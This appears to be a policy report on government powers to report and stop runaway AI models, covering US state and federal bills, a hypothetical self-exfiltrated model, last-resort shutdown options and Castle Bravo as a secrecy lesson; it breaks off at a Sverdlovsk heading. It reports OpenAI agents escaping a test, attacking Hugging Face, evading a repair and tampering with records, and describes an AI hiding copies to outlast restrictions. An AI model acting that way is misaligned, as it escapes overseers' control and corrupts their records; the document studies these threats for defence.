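California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If there is an imminent threat to life, it must inform law enforcement within 24 hours. The law also addresses unreleased models by requiring the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

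New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to SB 53's, with higher fines for repeat violations. Neither law gives officials the power to order a shutdown.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that timely reports help the government respond when dangerous abilities emerge, but its fifteen-day reporting deadline is strange for that purpose. If the law had covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI could have waited until early August to report it, about three weeks after Hugging Face removed the agents. The European Union's Code of Practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It also establishes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

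California may soon go further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024, but in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he asked a panel of experts to consider a shutdown power (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to maintain verified procedures for carrying one out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

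According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. The panel also wants to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. These are still recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

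### Competing proposals in Washington

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to the US Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

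The bill would not have covered the event that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that involve systems offered to other people and that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. The bill also covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model could be in use for months before the law applied.

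Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a federal judge would decide whether to block a dangerous model. The draft defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, similar to the definition in SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make a detailed case that a model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

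The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim still considers its rules on company security and containment failures good. Anthropic has said it will revise the part about state laws.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes from two Democrats and a Republican. Their November outline, described in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes incident reports and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would let states adopt stronger rules. A discussion draft existed by early December, but Transformer reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

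| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions for an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in force | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat to life is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Report within 72 hours |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Report within 48 hours; state can order a shutdown |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Report within 15 days; Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
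| Anthropic's draft | Proposed | Commerce can ask a federal court to block a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Incident reports; federal emergency power |

Whether California's shutdown power would survive depends partly on Congress. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would have barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting and audits. In November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would override weaker state laws but keep those that give people more protection.

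### A model found on outside servers

Suppose that on Friday 8 January 2027, engineers at a frontier developer discover an unreleased model running on an outside cloud company's servers, which nobody at the developer rented. Nobody has been hurt, and the engineers cannot yet tell whether a thief copied the model or an agent copied itself.

In China, TC260's guidelines would advise a quick response, although they were written for public services and this model is not a public service. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report a serious incident. The developer would have to judge whether an escape that had harmed nobody counted as serious. Once officials knew, they could order the developer and a Chinese cloud company to shut the model down, and neither company would likely insist on a court hearing first.

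A developer in London would have no AI-specific duty to report the incident to anyone. If personal data were exposed, the developer would usually have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, which could do little about the model. The developer would probably call the AI Security Institute voluntarily, but the institute cannot order a shutdown. Ministers could ask the cloud company to help, and the company would have good reasons to agree. If it refused, ministers might have to choose between further persuasion and emergency regulations.

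A developer in San Francisco must first decide whether the event counts as an incident under SB 53, which is difficult while its engineers do not know whether the model escaped or was stolen. Theft of the model or loss of control counts only once it causes harm. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls even before it causes harm, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer might therefore have to report an agent that hid its escape, but not a stolen copy of the same model.

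If the event counts, California's ordinary deadline is Saturday 23 January. New York's is Monday 11 January, if its similar definition also covers the event. California's 24-hour rule would apply only if the developer thought somebody was in imminent danger. If the number of copies doubled daily without limit, one copy on Friday would become eight by Monday and more than 32,000 by 23 January. Real copies would run out of money or servers well before then, but 15 days is clearly too long to wait.

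Neither of these laws would let a state official order the servers shut down. The Commerce Department could send the developer a letter like the one in June, but forbidding the export of a model does little once somebody else is running it. The FBI might be the most useful agency. In 2021 it got a court's permission to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States without first asking their owners. It could seek a similar warrant in this case, provided the servers were in the country and a judge accepted that a crime was under way.

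The proposals would help less than their names suggest. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover an unreleased model. The California experts' proposal would require a report by Sunday and let the state act if the developer refused to, but this developer wants to stop the model and can't, because the cloud company controls the servers. A shutdown law should therefore also cover cloud companies and give them a contact who can confirm that an order is genuine. The House of Lords Library cites a stronger proposal from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware.

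### When an official may order a shutdown

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that the American proposals leave unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. A phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" would allow officials to act on a threat nobody had predicted, but also on a rumour or against a company they disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the June order.

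A numerical threshold such as 50 casualties or $1 billion is more precise, but it is hard to apply before the harm occurs. In the Friday case, nobody could reliably calculate the chance that the model would cause that much harm, so officials would have to argue about a forecast while the model was running.

A legal trigger would be easier to use if it relied on facts that someone can check within an hour, such as whether a model is running on computers without its developer's permission. That test alone would have missed the OpenAI agents in July, because the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's own computers while the agents attacked Hugging Face. A second trigger could cover an AI agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission and that its operator cannot promptly stop. A fixed list will still miss some unexpected capability events, so the law would also need a general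 clause, which could require more evidence or a second official's approval before use.

The threshold for a report should be much lower than the threshold for a shutdown, because a false alarm takes up only a few hours of officials' time, whereas a mistaken shutdown can cut off hospitals and businesses. Stopping an unreleased model mainly delays research, while stopping a popular one affects millions of people, so there is a good case for letting officials stop unreleased models on weaker evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, however, covers only models already offered to customers.

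Companies and officials also need to practise emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedures these laws would rely on. California's experts would require large developers to show that they can shut down their models. A useful drill would start with a weekend call to the duty officer and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the model.

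### Court review without a long delay

Anthropic's draft would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would require the government to prove its case when it knows least. American federal judges can sometimes issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side first. But a judge who must decide every technical question afresh and weigh the harm to the developer's business will probably need longer.

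The alternative is to let an official act first and require a court to approve the order soon afterwards. Under American surveillance law, for example, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Britain's emergency regulations work similarly, except that Parliament, rather than a court, must approve them.

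For AI, a named official could order a stop of up to seven days, limited to a particular model or group of servers. The official would have to give the company written reasons at once, and the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. The June controls lasted 19 days without review by a judge. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable 5 by 19 June, or let the order expire.

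Officials could still abuse this arrangement. A seven-day order could ruin a product launch, and an official could issue a new one as soon as the first expired unless the law required new evidence. Judges may also defer to national security claims they cannot easily test, so they would need access to independent technical experts. The public should eventually see the reasons for each order. For a model that may be spreading, a short order that a court must review still seems better than Anthropic's approach. Anthropic's approach is more suitable for a permanent ban, where there is time to hear both sides properly.

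Chatham House, a British research institute, also wants governments to have domestic powers to obtain data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, with limits set by courts and strict transparency rules. It suggests that these powers should take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Automatic activation seems reasonable for convening officials and demanding information. Automatically shutting down a widely used service would be riskier, because a false alarm could cause the disruption the power was meant to prevent.

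### Agreements drafted before a crisis

All these national powers are weaker if the servers in the Friday case are abroad. An American judge cannot send the FBI into a data centre in another country, and officials there may suspect that the developer's government released the model deliberately. Chatham House proposes that states draft "off-the-shelf" agreements for such cases now and adopt them when a crisis makes that politically possible. It argues that crises rarely produce new forms of governance and more often activate existing ones.

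To make such a draft usable, states would need to settle its scope, main obligations and wording beforehand, and divide it into parts so that they could adopt only those that fitted the crisis. They would also need existing bodies that could carry it out or monitor it. Harder questions, such as how to share the costs, could wait until states decided to bring the agreement into force.

Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. The case shows that a draft can be kept ready until the politics changes. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the amendment took effect in 2019, ten years after countries first proposed one, while somebody who finds a runaway AI model needs help within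 a day.

Governments need an agreement in force before an emergency, even if it covers very little. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They did not have to trust each other's intentions or agree on how many weapons to keep.

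An AI version could require a government that learns a model has escaped to another country to warn that country's government and share enough technical information to identify the model. The receiving government would ask the cloud company to isolate the servers and preserve the evidence. Both governments would name a contact office staffed at all hours. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China for much the same reason. A government could still lie about whether an escape was accidental, but a warning with verifiable data, sent before the other country noticed anything, would be more believable than a denial afterwards.

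Chatham House also suggests preparing procedures that international organisations can use without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The network of national AI safety institutes could host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. Starting with those countries is probably quickest, but China is outside their intelligence-sharing groups and trains some of the most capable downloadable models, so the teams would still need a way to reach China.

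## Last-resort ways to stop an AI that has spread

Warnings between governments are useful while a runaway model is on a few servers that somebody can find and switch off. If copies were running in many countries, no single organisation would have the authority to stop them all, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Nobody has reported such a spread, but parts of the process have worked in the laboratory. Euronews (2026) described an experiment by Palisade Research in which AI models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more machines. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target machines, so it is unclear how far the models would get in well-maintained networks. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might soon infect smart televisions and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon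 be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Vox that people suggest "wild options" for stopping an AI that has spread as if they were viable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that officials already know the AI is an imminent threat to humanity or to the US government.

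### A nuclear explosion in space

One last resort would be to explode a nuclear warhead at high altitude, with the aim of destroying the computers the AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. This induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which can burn out small components connected to it.

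An electromagnetic pulse would be much weaker inside a data centre than outside. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in 1962, put out street lights about 1,400 kilometres away in Hawaii, but that is poor evidence of what a pulse would do to a modern data centre.

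The attack would also take many warheads. Each explosion produces a field above three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and the length of the pauses needed is unknown.

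Long power lines pick up more of the electromagnetic pulse than short wires do, so people might lose their electricity while shielded copies of the AI survived. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. If officials knew which buildings the AI was in, they could cut the power to those buildings instead. Vermeer therefore doubts that the pulse is viable.

### Shutting down the internet

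Cutting the connections between copies of the AI could stop them from spreading and working together. The internet has no central switch, but Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it.

| Target | What officials would do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | Make the largest network operators stop announcing how to reach them | Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller networks |
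| Domain names | Shut down the 13 root servers of the system that turns names into numerical addresses | Other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, besides private lines and satellites |

A capable AI does not need the domain name system, which exists because people find names easier to remember than numeric addresses. The system still looks like the easiest target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day.

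Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though not stop it. This could slow the AI down. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter uses one byte. Sending it takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days over a link a hundred times slower. A smaller model would take less time to send, and a downloadable one may already be stored on the other side of the disconnected links.

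Banks, emergency services, industrial control systems and armed forces rely on the internet, so shutting it down would do great harm even if it worked. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to coordinate their removal without the internet.

### Sending another AI after it

Vermeer's third option is a specialised AI that spreads from computer to computer, like the rogue AI it is fighting. One version, "digital vermin", would use up computing power on pointless calculations to leave less for the rogue AI. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

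Both would have to break into other people's computers, and digital vermin would slow down whatever else ran on them, including hospital systems. A built-in off switch would help owners recover afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. This happened to the attacker behind the 2017 WannaCry worm, which stopped spreading after seven hours because a security researcher triggered an accidental kill switch in its code (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*).

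A hunter/killer AI would have one advantage: its operators could give it whole data centres, while its opponent would have to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. The essay *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If so, this option would work only by creating a second danger of the same kind.

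Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, but highly speculative. He suggests using them first, then disrupting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. His conclusions are a strong argument against planning to act alone at the last minute. They apply less to shutdowns that many countries agree on in advance, which he did not analyze but thinks could be more effective.

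### Matching the response to the event

Ross Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, offers a framework for choosing less extreme measures. He first distinguishes events in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan is useful only for the first kind. For the second, he recommends changing infrastructure beforehand so that recovery becomes possible.

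Gruetzemacher separates accidental events from adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against human control. He recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents. Against an adversarial AI, he wants officials to escalate in steps and keep each measure in force until they verify that the threat is gone. He also sorts events into three classes by how much infrastructure the response would disrupt.

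| Class | Accidental event | Adversarial event |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic stops, speed limits on decisions, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of a national network into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
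| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

In his view, a measure is justified when the event would do about as much damage as the measure itself. That test is hard for an internet shutdown to meet. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry could have cost about $100 billion. The world economy produces more than $300 billion a day, so a shutdown that stopped a third of production would cost as much in one day.

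An accidental case could arise if hundreds of electricity suppliers used AI agents to buy power. On a cold evening, one agent raises its bids and the others respond. Within minutes they have bought the reserves that the grid operator needs. No agent is trying to escape, so a preset limit on how fast each can change its bids should stop the escalation. Staff would then correct the bidding rule and restart the agents in a restricted "safe mode". If the limit works, the event does not become loss of control in the strict sense.

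The framework handles this case well, but Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default if the breaker itself malfunctions. That is safe here only if staff can still buy electricity manually.

The earlier example, in which engineers found a model on an outside company's servers one Friday, becomes an adversarial case if they establish that the model copied itself there. Gruetzemacher calls this stage the "self-exfiltration window", when the model is capable but still depends on computers that people can identify. The cloud company would first isolate those servers. If copies appeared elsewhere, officials would move to Class 1 and shut down whole cloud regions or parts of the network.

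Gradual escalation is risky here because the model can spread while officials prepare the next step. If they also wait until the damage matches the harm a stronger measure would cause, they will probably act too late. They should therefore weigh that harm against the damage they expect, not the damage so far. On the Friday evening, this comparison could justify shutting down an entire cloud region even though nobody had been hurt.

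Lifting the restrictions would be harder still. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that restrictions have ended, it reassembles the AI. Replacing the affected equipment would make it nearly certain that no copy remained, but he doubts that anyone would do this except after an extreme disaster. Officials would have to decide how much doubt to accept, and the framework has no rule for this.

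It also does not explain how to tell which kind of event is under way. OpenAI's agents in July were trying to score well on a test, which suggests an accident, but they also got around a repair and tampered with records. When the evidence is mixed, treating the event as adversarial seems safer, because an automatic reset could let a hostile system back in.

### What a delay costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the number of copies doubles every two days. After *t* days there are 2^(*t*/2) times as many. A four-day delay therefore means 4 times as many copies, and a 14-day delay 128 times as many. Other doubling times give very different results:

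| Doubling time | After a 4-day delay | After a 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 times as many | 16,384 times as many |
| 2 days | 4 times as many | 128 times as many |
| 7 days | 1.5 times as many | 4 times as many |

Growth has to stop when the copies run out of computing power. If 100 copies can reach enough machines to run 5,000 copies, and their number doubles every two days, they will fill those machines in just over 11 days. After that, delay adds no more copies, though it may give the existing ones time to hide or cause harm.

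*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) shows the assumptions behind steady doubling. In its simplest model, every agent regularly tries to add others. A share *q* of these attempts succeeds, each success adds *κ* agents on average, and a share *μ* of existing agents disappears in the same period. The number of agents *N* then changes at a rate of *N*(*κq* − *μ*) per period, so it grows only if *κq* is greater than *μ*.

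Suppose each attempt to spread takes a day, a quarter of attempts succeed, each success adds two agents, and defenders remove 15% of the agents a day. The number of agents then doubles about every two days. It would shrink if defenders kept removing more than 50% a day, so they would not have to find every agent at once.

The result depends on these rates staying constant and on computing power not becoming scarce. In practice, defenders would repair flaws, and a larger population might be easier to notice. But agents that share their discoveries may succeed more often as their numbers grow. Crawley and Tanaka show that this can create a critical size, below which a population dies out and above which it keeps growing. In one example, the critical size is about 463 agents, and a population that starts with 16 dies out.

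These figures illustrate the theory and are not measurements. Still, the example suggests that a safety test on a small group may be misleading. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on groups of agents doing cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes limits on the number of agents and their total spending among the measures available to a company using them. Such limits would automatically stop a group from growing or spending beyond a set level, unless the agents got computing power elsewhere.

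### Defences based on physical limits

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. This challenges the common assumption that such an AI could defeat any defence. They want to make an attack require a lot of resources and increase the chance that someone notices it in time to respond, though they do not promise perfect security.

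One example is a secret message from Alice to Bob that an AI tries to read. The protection gets stronger as the imagined AI becomes more capable, ending with a "one-time pad", in which Alice combines her message with a random key of the same length that she and Bob share and never reuse. Every possible message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computing can identify the right one without the key.

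This guarantee has been proven mathematically. Most encryption has no such proof, as the AI discoveries of November showed. A defence against superintelligence should therefore rely on proven limits where it can. But one-time pads are impractical for most uses, because Alice and Bob must first exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they want to send.

The AI might also persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker, especially if several people have to approve an action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people independently, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But the chances would not be independent if one forged order could fool all three.

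*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND work, objects that people have already defeated some of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached computers with no internet connection in an Iranian nuclear facility. Adding safeguards around the world could also take years, which might be too long if AI improved quickly. And a superintelligence might discover new science that made the safeguards irrelevant.

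The reply still welcomes the idea, because defences at the target would work against any AI, including downloadable models, whoever built it. It also finds the proposal to require several people's approval more convincing than the technical safeguards.

Past breaches are a good reason not to rely on any single barrier, though they do not refute a defence meant to make attacks harder and expose attackers. The approach seems most credible for a few critical systems. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that robots should stop unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from people, with the check built into their hardware. He also wants power stations to keep a manual shutdown that no hacker can override, and to require two people present for a restart. Protecting every water supply, factory and vehicle this way would be far harder.

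### Making a shutdown bearable

Manual switches are of little use if officials are too afraid of the consequences to use them. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after the loss of infrastructure, though he says no country has acted on that research. Medicines and winter gas supplies also need attention. Without the internet, shops and pharmacies would need another way to order and deliver essentials, and people would need another way to pay.

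Large data centres usually have their own backup generators, so cutting a region's electricity could leave homes without power while the AI kept running. Officials would do better to arrange separate shutdowns for data centres, including their generators, and to keep hospitals, water pumps and emergency radio supplied. If hospitals had three days of fuel, a wider power cut could last no longer than that without new deliveries.

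For operators who shut down a power grid to stop an AI, restarting it is just as important. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025, and engineers had restored most of it by the next morning. In an AI emergency, engineers would first have to check the control systems for a hidden AI. To prepare, grid operators would need clean copies of their control software, stored offline, and staff who could work without the usual networks.

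In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for such preparations. He expects AI accidents to become common, and argues that a country that recovers well could eventually gain more from AI than one that developed it first. Households, companies and local authorities can do much of the work without waiting for a national AI policy. Stored food, spare medicine and working generators are also useful in a storm or power cut, so the money would not be wasted if no rogue AI appeared.

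## Accidents in secret weapons programmes: Castle Bravo and Sverdlovsk

Apart from general supplies such as stored food and working generators, most emergency preparations depend on somebody reporting the danger, and people who run a secret programme have reasons not to. The American and Soviet governments both gave the public false explanations after weapons accidents. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a fishing boat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk.

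### Two wrong forecasts

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to yield about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

Castle Bravo's fusion fuel contained two forms of lithium, but its designers counted on only one, lithium-6, to add to the yield. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), their model left out the reaction between lithium-7 and neutrons, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. That reaction added a great deal of energy. The next test, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times the prediction, for the same reason. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that exactly how the scientists went wrong is still classified, so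 this explanation may be incomplete.

The error in the predicted yield may also have made less difference to the victims than people usually assume. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department, found that the designers had warned the test's leaders in February that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. They also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so he had some reason to play down its mistake. But his account does not clear the planners, because it implies that they misjudged the fallout too.

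That forecast relied partly on a test in 1952, after which monitors could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. One theory was that the rest had stayed high in the atmosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. In December 1953, another government project concluded that nobody had taken measurements that would have detected the missing debris if it had come down, so the planners were treating a gap in the data as mild evidence of safety. They did not fully trust the theory and added safety margins, but they still pictured the dangerous debris as a column 15 miles wide. The top of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles and dropped heavy particles of coral within hours.

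### Two days on Rongelap

Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours. The first warning came from neighbouring Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 6:45 a.m. | The bomb explodes |
| 1:18 p.m. | An automatic monitor on Rongerik detects radiation |
| 2:50 p.m. | The monitor's pen goes off the scale |
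| About 4 p.m. | The news reaches the command ship |
| About 9 p.m. | Rongerik reports that the pen is still off the scale |
| 2 March, 11:30 a.m. | An officer sent to check Rongerik starts an evacuation on his own initiative |
| 1:40 p.m. | A survey aircraft confirms dangerous radiation on Rongelap, and the commander orders an evacuation |
| 3 March, morning | A destroyer and a seaplane take people off Rongelap |
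| 4 March | Another destroyer evacuates Utirik Atoll |

The detection lag was about nine hours, counting to when the first report reached the ship, but the commander took almost 22 more hours to order the islanders' evacuation. Secrecy explains little of the delay. A tracking aircraft seemed to have found clean air near Rongerik, but it had changed its route and never gone there. Nobody had taught the weather crew what the monitor's readings meant, and one sergeant called the monitor "one screwy recorder". Two requests for urgent survey flights sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

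The islanders had no instructions for dealing with fallout. Jabwe, Rongelap's health practitioner, guessed what the powder was and closed the wells. The planners had decided not to move people before the test, partly because the US Pacific command thought it politically undesirable.

Kunkle and Ristvet report an estimated dose of 130 roentgens for people on Rongelap, more than 30 times the limit for test personnel. Many suffered skin burns and hair loss. The task force left about 400 people on a third atoll, Ailuk, although it expected them to receive up to five times the personnel limit and had two more destroyers available. It may have feared accidents during an evacuation through the surf, but it accepted a dose for the islanders that it would not have accepted for most of its own staff.

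### How the world found out

A Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* ("Lucky Dragon No. 5"), was fishing about 85 miles east of Bikini. It was outside the official danger area, but the United States had drawn that area to stop foreign observers from measuring the explosions, and it did not show where fallout might land. The 23 crew members sailed home with radiation sickness, and the press first reported the story on 16 March, 15 days after the test. The United States then made the danger area ten times as large.

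Japanese doctors asked what the ash contained so that they could treat the men. According to the National Security Archive, American specialists withheld its composition for security reasons. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Some American doctors blamed an infection from his many blood transfusions, while others suspected that radiation had aggravated his liver disease. Nobody knows whether his doctors could have saved him if they had known what the ash contained.

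At the end of March, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the fallout on a shift in the wind. Scientists at the test site had already traced much of it to the top of the cloud, and on 9 April the task force told the commission that the winds had differed little from the forecast. Strauss's explanation nevertheless lasted for decades. It misled the victims and suggested the wrong remedy, since a better weather forecast would not have corrected the planners' mistaken assumptions about the cloud.

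### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

American scientists had made a far more important calculation in secret 12 years earlier. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might make the air hot enough for its nitrogen to fuse. If each reaction heated the air enough to cause more, the reactions could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

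The group calculated that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who checked this, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the fear was "absolute nonsense". Teller and two colleagues were more cautious in a secret report dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

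Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reassuring calculation should not settle such a question. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

A report can estimate the chance of catastrophe only by assuming that its own argument is right. Suppose its estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

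A second argument reduces that risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But few people in a secret project can supply a second argument, and they have often learned the same assumptions from one another.

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) applies this reasoning to Castle Bravo. It credits the wartime scientists with taking Teller's fear seriously. But nobody outside the project reviewed their work, and they wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in such a calculation should be below 1%. He doubts that it was, because American weapons scientists later made a huge mistake about Bravo, which they had studied for longer and with better knowledge of fusion.

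*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a newsletter essay, argues that the physicists acted responsibly because some of the best scientists of their generation did the calculation and reviewed it together. That is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it does not address Ord's complaint that they were the only reviewers.

The comparison is loose, because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, which could easily be too high or too low. The ignition group only had to show that the reaction fell short, so it could choose pessimistic assumptions and leave a margin for error. Such a margin covers many mistakes, but perhaps not an overlooked reaction like the one involving lithium at Bravo. Nor can we infer from one famous failure how often such calculations go wrong. Ord's practical suggestion is still convincing. He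 would have had one team argue against the bomb and another repeat the analysis from scratch, and a secret project could have done both without telling anyone outside.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

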